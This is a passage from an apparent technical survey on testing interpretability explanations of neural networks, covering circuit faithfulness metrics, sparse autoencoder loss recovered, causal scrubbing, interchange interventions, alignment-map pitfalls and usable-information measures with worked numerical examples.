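f = (circuit's logit difference − empty circuit's) / (intact model's − empty circuit's)

The logit difference here is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer. If the intact model scores 3 and the empty circuit scores −3, a circuit that scores 0 has f = 3/6, or 50%. The simple ratio that Wang and colleagues used would give it 0%, because that ratio leaves out the empty circuit's score.

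A method can produce circuits of any size, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. The area under the curve of f against size is larger when the circuits perform the task well. The area between the curve and f = 1 grows with any departure from the model, including when a circuit performs the task better than the model does. Suppose a method's circuits score 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 0.6 over the other half. The first area is 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but the second is 0.4 instead of 0. The second is the better measure for someone who wants to know how the model works, including its mistakes.

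Both areas give half their weight to circuits that keep at least half of the model's edges. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand should also look at the scores for small sizes.

Mueller and colleagues found that two families of methods located circuits best. One uses gradients to estimate the effect of each ablation without running it, and the other learns which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a task built on the benchmark, combining several methods improved results, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

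Common rules make scores comparable, but they don't ensure that a circuit works on slightly different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for GPT-2 circuits that keep 5% of the edges. A circuit that one gradient-based method found using ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because the circuit scored low even on the original sentences, this is weak evidence about how good circuits generalise, but it shows that a circuit for a benchmark's best-studied task can still describe the model's behaviour poorly.

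### Splicing in a sparse autoencoder

The same kind of test works for a sparse autoencoder. A researcher replaces the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and runs the later layers as usual. The increase in loss shows how much the reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions. This tests the features as a set but not their labels, which could all be wrong without changing the result.

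Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder could recover 98.2% of the loss against a zero baseline, and still leave the model only as good as one trained with 10% of the compute, because a loss recovered score hides the size of the gap:

remaining increase in loss = (1 − loss recovered) × (baseline loss − intact loss)

If zeroing the layer raises the loss by 10 nats, a score of 98.2% still leaves an increase of 0.18 nats, which is large compared with the gains from more training. Suppose that further training could remove 1.5 nats of the intact model's loss, and that this part scales as compute to the power −0.05. Training with a tenth of the compute would then raise the loss by 1.5 × (10^0.05 − 1) ≈ 0.18 nats. These are not GPT-4's actual numbers, but they show how a seemingly tiny error can cancel the benefit of a tenfold increase in training compute.

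Averaging over ordinary text can also hide damage to abilities that few tokens depend on. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on arithmetic, and the autoencoder destroys this ability, raising the loss on those tokens from 1 nat to 6. The average loss rises by only 0.05 nats, so the autoencoder still recovers 99.5% of the same 10-nat gap. Reports of loss recovered should therefore also give the increase in nats, the KL divergence from the intact model, and results on the abilities that matter to the user.

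### Testing circuits against chance

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the usual expectations about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from small models compiled from known programs. The other four were for continuing a repeated pattern (induction), identifying indirect objects, completing a date range with a later year (greater-than), and naming the next variable in a Python function's documentation (docstring).

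Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's share to lie between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should have no statistical relationship to how well the intact model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing edges from those.

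| Circuit | Prompts on which it beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Identical by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect objects | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main results list a pass, but according to its appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful.

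The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that was 0.1% worse than the model on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors would pass if it scored above the model as often as below it. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

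They also ran more lenient tests against random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, even a random circuit of that size will usually lack something important. If a task needs 50 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of inclusion, the chance of including all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Beating random circuits therefore shows that a circuit is not arbitrary, but falls well short of showing that it is correct.

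Removing the circuit and measuring the damage was less reliable. When Shi and colleagues used replacement values from altered prompts, knocking out the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more harm than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead (zero ablation). They concluded that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to show how good a circuit is.

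### Looking for the worst prompt

An auditor may care less about average agreement than about the prompts on which the explanation fails. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured the KL divergence between model and circuit on a million pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. One prompt in each pair was the input, and the other supplied the replacement values. When they matched the pairs as the original studies had, so that little differed except the names, variables or years, the results were:

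| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Indirect objects | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The failures occur on ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model's top prediction is "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favours "Jacob". The greater-than circuit does much better here than in Shi and colleagues' strict tests. It can do worse than the model on nearly every prompt and still make almost the same predictions, so an auditor might reasonably trust it more than the other two.

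uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also combined inputs and replacement prompts freely, so that the place and the object could differ as well. The average KL for indirect objects then rose from 0.59 to 5.15. They argue that this is fair, because the claimed mechanism doesn't depend on places or objects. It is nevertheless a harder test than the one for which the circuit was designed, and the increase shows how much the circuit relies on closely matched replacements.

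Looking at the worst cases can help identify what a circuit is missing. Many of the worst cases here involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But four of the ten worst pairs in the freely combined test involved a basketball, so romance is at best part of the explanation.

Sampling can bound how common bad failures are. With 1,282 independent samples, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a narrower margin requires 31,236 samples. Random sampling cannot rule out a worse prompt outside the sample, however large the sample is.

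### Proving a bound

A proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small models to make such proofs shorter. They replace whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that hurt performance most, which they call pessimal ablation. In the two-bit model, this would mean always replacing *a* with its opposite, for a loss of 2.083 nats. If the model still performs well with these replacements, its real performance must be at least as good.

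The 151 models each had one layer with a single attention head, and had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all.

The explanation makes most of those checks unnecessary. The head blends the numbers it attends to, so if the model finds the maximum when the smaller numbers are all 17 and when they are all 23, it will also find it when they are a mix of 17s and 23s. The last number in the sequence has a special role, so the proof treats it separately. As a result, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace parts of the model with simple approximations.

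| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation as far as possible | 2 million | 31.6% |

For comparison, always answering 63 would be right about 6% of the time. The table shows that using the explanation cuts computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an explanation good, treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity for this reason. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally stronger for models that the simplified explanation fitted more closely.

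A weak guarantee doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because the weakness may come from the proof. Removing one algebraic trick for bounding a sum lowered the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation, although the model and the explanation had not changed.

The larger obstacle is noise from approximation errors. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices that the model multiplies together, each error was small. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

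## Swapping internal states to test a claimed algorithm

Ablation can show which components a behaviour depends on. It is less suited to showing what information each component processes, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A claim that a network follows a particular algorithm is a claim about that information. To test it, a researcher can move an internal state from one input to another and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

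Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and somebody claims that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain internal state, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. She then runs it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records that state. She runs the base input again, replacing the state with the one she recorded. If the claim is right, the state now holds 4 + 5 = 9. The third number is still 3, so the output must be 9 + 3 = 12.

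An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so moving any two of them raises the total by 6. A different source separates the possibilities:

| What the state really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 15 |
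| Sum of all three | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A Stanford AI Lab post explains the method with the same kind of network but a better pair of inputs, (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6). The claimed algorithm then predicts 14, while a state holding the sum of the last two numbers would give 12.

### From single swaps to a score

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does after the matching swap. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the score equals ordinary accuracy. With different inputs, the two scores can differ widely. Suppose the three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the state really holds the sum of the last two. The network still adds correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 100%. But the claim that the state holds the sum of the first two predicts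 the right output for only 6.7% of random swaps, and only by coincidence.

This score is based on causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a common foundation for many interpretability methods. The theory requires an alignment between the algorithm and the network, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons, leaves the remaining neurons unassigned, and specifies which neuron values correspond to each value of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, the researcher changes the network's neurons, lets the network finish running, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. In the second, she translates the change into the algorithm's terms and then runs the algorithm with that change.

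Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes, split into two pairs. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate result gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, and swapping both from different sources gives 81³ = 531,441. The researchers set a small network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm, and it passed every test. A language model has too many possible swaps to run them all, so researchers estimate the score from a sample.

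Few explanations of trained networks are exact, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. The researcher chooses a measure of the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, a probability for each swap, and a statistic to summarise the distances. Interchange accuracy is the special case that scores each swap by whether the results match exactly, then averages the scores. For the adding network, someone might prefer the average numerical error, because an output of 13 is closer to the predicted 12 than an output of 40. An auditor might want the largest error over all swaps instead.

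### Finding where a variable is stored

So far the variable has had a state to itself. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other things. Let S be the sum of the first two numbers and w the third number, and suppose two neurons hold

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6w and h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8w

The rest of the network computes 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + w. For the base (1, 2, 3) the neurons are (0.6, 4.2), and for the source (4, 5, 6) they are (3.6, 10.2). Swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 6.6, and swapping only the second gives 14.4. Neither output is 12, even though the network does compute S on the way to its answer.

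Rotating the coordinates solves this. The direction (0.8, 0.6) carries only S, so the researcher swaps the component along that direction and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. The neurons' values become (5.4, 7.8), and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It starts from an arbitrary rotation, performs many swaps in the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs match the predictions, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Researchers measure interchange accuracy on input pairs that the search did not use. Geiger and colleagues report that the method works for a network trained on the shapes task, where inspecting the weights gives no indication of whether the network follows the algorithm.

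The search optimises the same score that is used as evidence. A high score therefore shows that some rotation makes the swaps produce the outputs the claimed algorithm predicts, but not that the network uses that direction when nobody is intervening. The strongest objections to the method concern this gap.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, whereas an interchange changes the answer in a way the algorithm predicts. A hypothesis about the network implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at certain points. For example, if a state holds only the sum of the first two numbers, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (3, 0, 8) should not affect the answer. The method makes every kind of swap the hypothesis permits in a single run and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

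For the adding network and the input (1, 2, 3), whose correct total is 6, one run could go like this:

1. The output should depend only on the total, so pick another input that also totals 6, such as (4, 1, 1).
2. For that input, the state for the first two numbers should hold 5. Take it from a random input whose first two numbers add up to 5, such as (2, 3, 9). Take the state for the third number from a random input that ends in 1, such as (7, 0, 1).
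3. Give every part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant its value from some other random input.
4. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and compare the output with 6.

If the hypothesis divides the computation into more stages, the procedure repeats its second and third steps until it reaches the input, making new random choices each time. The average loss over many runs then goes into the loss recovered formula, with shuffled answers as the baseline.

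Redwood's researchers tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, even though it starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones. They first claimed that two attention heads check those two conditions, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. A second claim described how the first two heads get their information, and another described how the third head gets its information.

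| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check, plus how the first two do it | 88% |
| What the three heads check, plus how the third does it | 84% |
| All three claims | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed because each extra claim permits more swaps. Testing the full hypothesis combines pieces from up to 51 different inputs in one run. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonably but not completely accurate.

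The same pattern makes a causal scrubbing score hard to interpret alone. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100% even though it explains nothing. A specific hypothesis that scores 72% can be more informative than a vaguer one that scores 88%.

The other test concerned induction, such as expecting "Potter" after "Harry" because "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. A simple account of a two-layer model is that a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and a second-layer head looks for a token marked "Harry" and copies it. On web text where this pattern tends to help, the account recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then let the second-layer head compare runs of three tokens instead of single ones, let more first-layer information reach it, and accounted separately for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats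 of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. Some of that rise comes from permitting fewer swaps, but the low first score still showed that a popular account of induction left out much of what the model was doing.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, was more pessimistic in a later review posted under *Causal scrubbing*. He wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, that he doubted anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that researchers should judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter agreed that the scores tend to look bad but noted successes on toy models, including an explanation of modular arithmetic that held up well. Low scores partly reflect how strict the test is. It swaps states only when the hypothesis gives them exactly the same value,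 but it makes so many swaps at once that small errors can accumulate. Low scores are good evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but weaker evidence that no better one exists.

### False hypotheses that pass

Even a high score leaves part of the algorithm untested, because causal scrubbing tests only the steps that a hypothesis lists, not how the model computes each one. If one step is "first plus second", addition and a lookup table permit the same swaps and get the same score. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges this limit and describes the method as a check on a given interpretation rather than a guarantee that the interpretation is mechanistic.

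Swapping internal states can sometimes distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output. "Add the first two, then the third" and "add the last two, then the first" always give the same total, but they store different sums as the intermediate state and so permit different swaps. Researchers can divide the hypothesis into smaller steps until any remaining ambiguity about the algorithm no longer matters.

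Variables that always occur together cause a similar problem. If every long sentence in the dataset is also formal, no permitted swap can show whether a state represents length or formality. The researcher then needs new inputs that separate the two, as Šekrst and Geld recommend for NLA statements about being tested.

Errors can also cancel in the average. Imagine a network that answers yes-or-no questions with a shortcut. On easy questions the shortcut points to the right answer, which gets a probability of 82% and a loss of 0.2. On hard questions it usually misleads, so the right answer gets only 37% and the loss is 1.0. Somebody claims that an internal state holds the right answer, when it really holds the result of the shortcut. The claim permits swaps between any two questions with the same right answer, so let each easy question exchange states with a hard one:

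| | Loss before swaps | Loss after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Hard questions | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mean is unchanged, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss. Interchange accuracy would have shown that the claim is false, because states taken from hard questions make the network rank the wrong answer higher. If half the source questions were hard, the score would be only 50%.

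A false hypothesis can even make the network look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a guessing game in which the model must name a bit that it can't work out. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode and abstain in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model outputs the right answer in hard mode. The permitted swaps then include replacing a hard question with an easy one on which the model guessed the hard question's right answer. Half of the abstentions turn into correct answers, and the average rises to about 2.6.

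One repair is to compare losses input by input. In the yes-or-no example, the average absolute change is 0.8 instead of 0, so the false claim no longer passes. A commenter on the appendix proposed comparing the outputs themselves. The reply was that noise is a problem, and that errors can also cancel within a single input. Suppose three components contribute +1, +1 and −1 times the same quantity. An explanation that mentions only one of the positive components gives the right output every time. Causal scrubbing wouldn't detect the other two, because it takes all of a component's irrelevant inputs from the same random example, where those two contributions still cancel.

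Another repair is to let an opponent choose the swaps. In the appendix's scheme, the opponent adds details to the hypothesis and checks whether the score changes. In the guessing game, adding "and the mode must match" brings the average back down to 0.25, which shows that the original hypothesis left out something important. This method doesn't work on the yes-or-no questions. Requiring easy questions to swap only with easy ones restores the original losses, but their mean is still 0.6, so the score doesn't change. The opponent instead has to pick the most harmful swap the claim permits, which is to give every question a state from a hard one. The mean loss then rises to 1.0, and if "yes" and "no" are equally common, loss recovered falls to about −65%.

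Worst-case swaps are a harsh test of an explanation that is only roughly right, and the resulting score may not show how wrong the explanation is. Adding details to the hypothesis also has an unsolved problem. The opponent may want to divide the network's computation into steps that don't fit with the original ones, and Redwood's researchers had no general way to combine the two sets of steps.

### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

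A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a network must output a value a, which is +1 or −1, and its main pathway carries a. Elsewhere, the network has two neurons, u and v. On every input, u equals a but doesn't affect the output, and v is 0. The output is positive when a + 2v is positive.

Swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because v is 0 on every input and the network doesn't use u. Suppose a is −1 in the base and +1 in the source, so that (u, v) is (−1, 0) in the base and (1, 0) in the source. An alignment search may select the diagonal direction, which weights u and v equally. Swapping the component along that direction changes the base's neurons to (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = +1, as it would if this location stored a and the network used it. The swap also works with the base and source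 reversed, so interchange accuracy is 100%. Yet nothing at this location affects the output on ordinary inputs, and the swap changes the output only because it gives v a value that neither input had.

Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned of "interpretability illusions", in which intervening on a subspace activates a dormant pathway and misrepresents the mechanism at work. Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in reply that, among other things, explanations found by distributed alignment search still let people predict and control what the network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount this exchange in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and consider the dispute resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

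Whether such an explanation is good enough depends largely on its purpose. In the toy network, the diagonal direction controls the answer, which is all someone who wants to steer the model needs. But an auditor who monitored that location to predict the model's behavior would be watching neurons that normally play no part in the answer. She could discover this by swapping the two neurons separately, or by checking whether a state like (0, 1) ever occurs without intervention.

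### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be a rotation, or even linear, and a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it.

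The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same internal state.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network roughly shows why this is enough. Each input has its own state, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the state and recover anything about it, including the sum of its first two numbers. After the swap, the map must turn "first two sum to 9, third is 3" back into a state of the network. Some state leads to an output of 12, so the map can return that state. The network then gives the right output, even though the map added the 9 and 3.

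Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the person giving something away was mentioned first or second. Using a flexible neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the algorithm also aligned with the smaller ones. The smaller models scored lower after training than before it, so the score can't have been measuring how well a model had learned the algorithm.

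The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can find it from a limited sample or that it will work on new inputs. On a version of the shapes task, Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms, and interchange accuracy for one of them stayed at about 50% even with the flexible map. They attribute this to the map being too small. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. New names or other new content are therefore a much better test than new combinations of familiar ones.

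Restricting the map to rotations also helps. With linear maps, the score on the 410-million-parameter model rose over training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively appealing but couldn't justify it formally. They also noted that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. So even a linear map may supply part of the answer.

Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear, but the two papers partly differ in what they mean by the term. Both cite work on features that need several dimensions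 at once, and the first paper still counts these as linear. Most searches have used linear maps, so the lack of known exceptions is only modest support for the restriction.

For now, a researcher can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, the high score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Probes trained on activations have a similar problem, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself.

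### When several explanations pass

Even with no learned map, the tests may not pick out a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both, and another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first". The network was small enough that the researchers could search the possible explanations almost exhaustively.

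They first found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in all. They then started from algorithms instead, testing only two candidates, and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each candidate.

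The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates.

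A function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, so testing it can't rule out much. Language tasks have far more cases, so these counts don't carry over to them directly. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, though that task is simple too. They argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models should show why.

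Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in combining several kinds of test and in stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. The choice matters more to someone who plans to monitor one internal state or remove one mechanism, because explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far may point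 to different neurons. Before relying on one explanation, that person should look for an input or a swap for which the explanations predict different results, and run it.

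## Measuring how much information the explanation carries

A translation such as "playful verse about a rabbit" doesn't describe an algorithm, so it gives researchers no steps to test by swapping states. They can still ask how much of the activation's content it passes on. The basic measure is the mutual information between the text and a property of interest, Y, such as the word the model plans to rhyme on:

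I(Y; explanation) = H(Y) − H(Y | explanation)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y beforehand, in bits, and H(Y | explanation) is the average uncertainty left after reading.

### Text can't carry more than its activation

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, holds that processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with anything else. If a verbaliser sees only the activation, then

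I(Y; explanation) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; input)

A verbaliser's guesses about details are, on average, no better than the best guess possible from the activation. Suppose an activation leaves "rabbit" and "mouse" equally likely. A text that mentions a rabbit sounds more specific than one that mentions a small animal, but it is wrong half the time.

The theorem doesn't rule out a verbaliser doing computation that the model never did. An activation that encodes "17 × 24" also determines the answer, so a verbaliser that can multiply may write "408" even if the model hasn't computed it. Denamganaï discusses results in which explanations drew on the verbaliser's own processing in this way. Counting bits can't detect this, because in the theorem's sense the activation already contained the answer.

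A more basic weakness of mutual information as a score is that it doesn't change under any scrambling that someone could in principle undo, so an encrypted activation carries as many bits as the original. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, a language model from Google. They assumed that BERT never produces the same activation for two different sentences or positions. The activations then identify the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, and searching them for more is pointless.

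The same reasoning applies to auditing. For a model with known, fixed weights, the input determines the activation, so an auditor with the transcript and unlimited computing power would learn nothing more from the activation. But the activation can reveal a fact about the model that the auditor doesn't know, such as a secret someone trained into it. Two models with different secrets can produce different activations from the same transcript, and Denamganaï notes that activation oracles have recovered such secrets.

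Real readers have limited data and computing power, which can reverse the theoretical ranking. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a simpler method that gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In Turkish, their probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. In principle, BERT's activation contains at least as much information, because it identifies the word, and the word determines the fastText numbers. The probes had too few examples to learn how to extract all of it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract.

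### What a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the reader, and let f[x](y) be the probability that rule f gives to the right answer y after seeing x. The uncertainty left for this reader is the average loss of the best available rule:

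H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V it can be much lower.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and Y is whether they match. Someone who sees both numbers knows Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the two numbers into a probability. Neither number alone helps predict whether they match, and no choice of weights improves on answering 50% every time. The probe's loss is 1 bit with or without the activation, so the usable information is 0.

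A verbaliser now reads the activation and writes "match" or "differ", and it is right 90% of the time. A reader who knows this can give the stated answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

| What the reader sees | Mutual information with Y | Usable by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The verbaliser's text | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

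The text contains less information than the activation but is more useful to this reader. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example of the same effect. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because it creates no new information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the language model Qwen3-8B can identify facts about a document's author more accurately from NLA text than from the document itself, for almost every phrasing of the question. The same effect may explain this result.

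The score depends on which readers V includes. If the verbaliser always swapped "match" and "differ", a probe trained on its text would learn the swap and still get 0.53 bits. A person who took the words literally, with 90% confidence, would have a loss of 3 bits. Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore the text, so this person does best to ignore it, and the usable information is 0. To detect private codes like the one in Explanation 3, researchers therefore have to fix how the reader understands words before looking at the answers.

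Averages can also hide misleading explanations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which compares the probability of the right answer with and without the information. In the example, a correct text raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits, while a wrong text lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 and scores log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits. A negative score means the reader would have done better without the text, so an auditor could use the scores to find the explanations that misled readers most.

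Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues point out that one popular estimator of mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once, or 10 bits for 1,024 examples. For usable information, they prove error bounds that typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as long as V isn't too complex. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to whole networks, relating two ways of judging whether they are similar, by what they do and by their internal states.

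The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is closely related to usable information. Xu and colleagues show that when a linear reader predicts numbers and is scored by squared error, usable information equals FVE multiplied by the total variance. For an NLA's FVE, the reader is the reconstructor. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses FVE to measure how much information a text preserves. It compares a model with fine-tuned versions of itself and computes the mean and variance once, from the original model, so that all scores have the same zero point.

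### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Researchers usually estimate what an activation contains by training a probe and reporting its accuracy. But a powerful probe, like a flexible alignment map, can do much of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this:

1. Choose a real task, such as labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech.
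2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label. If "walk" gets the label for adjectives, it keeps that label in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them word by word.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity.

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

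| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

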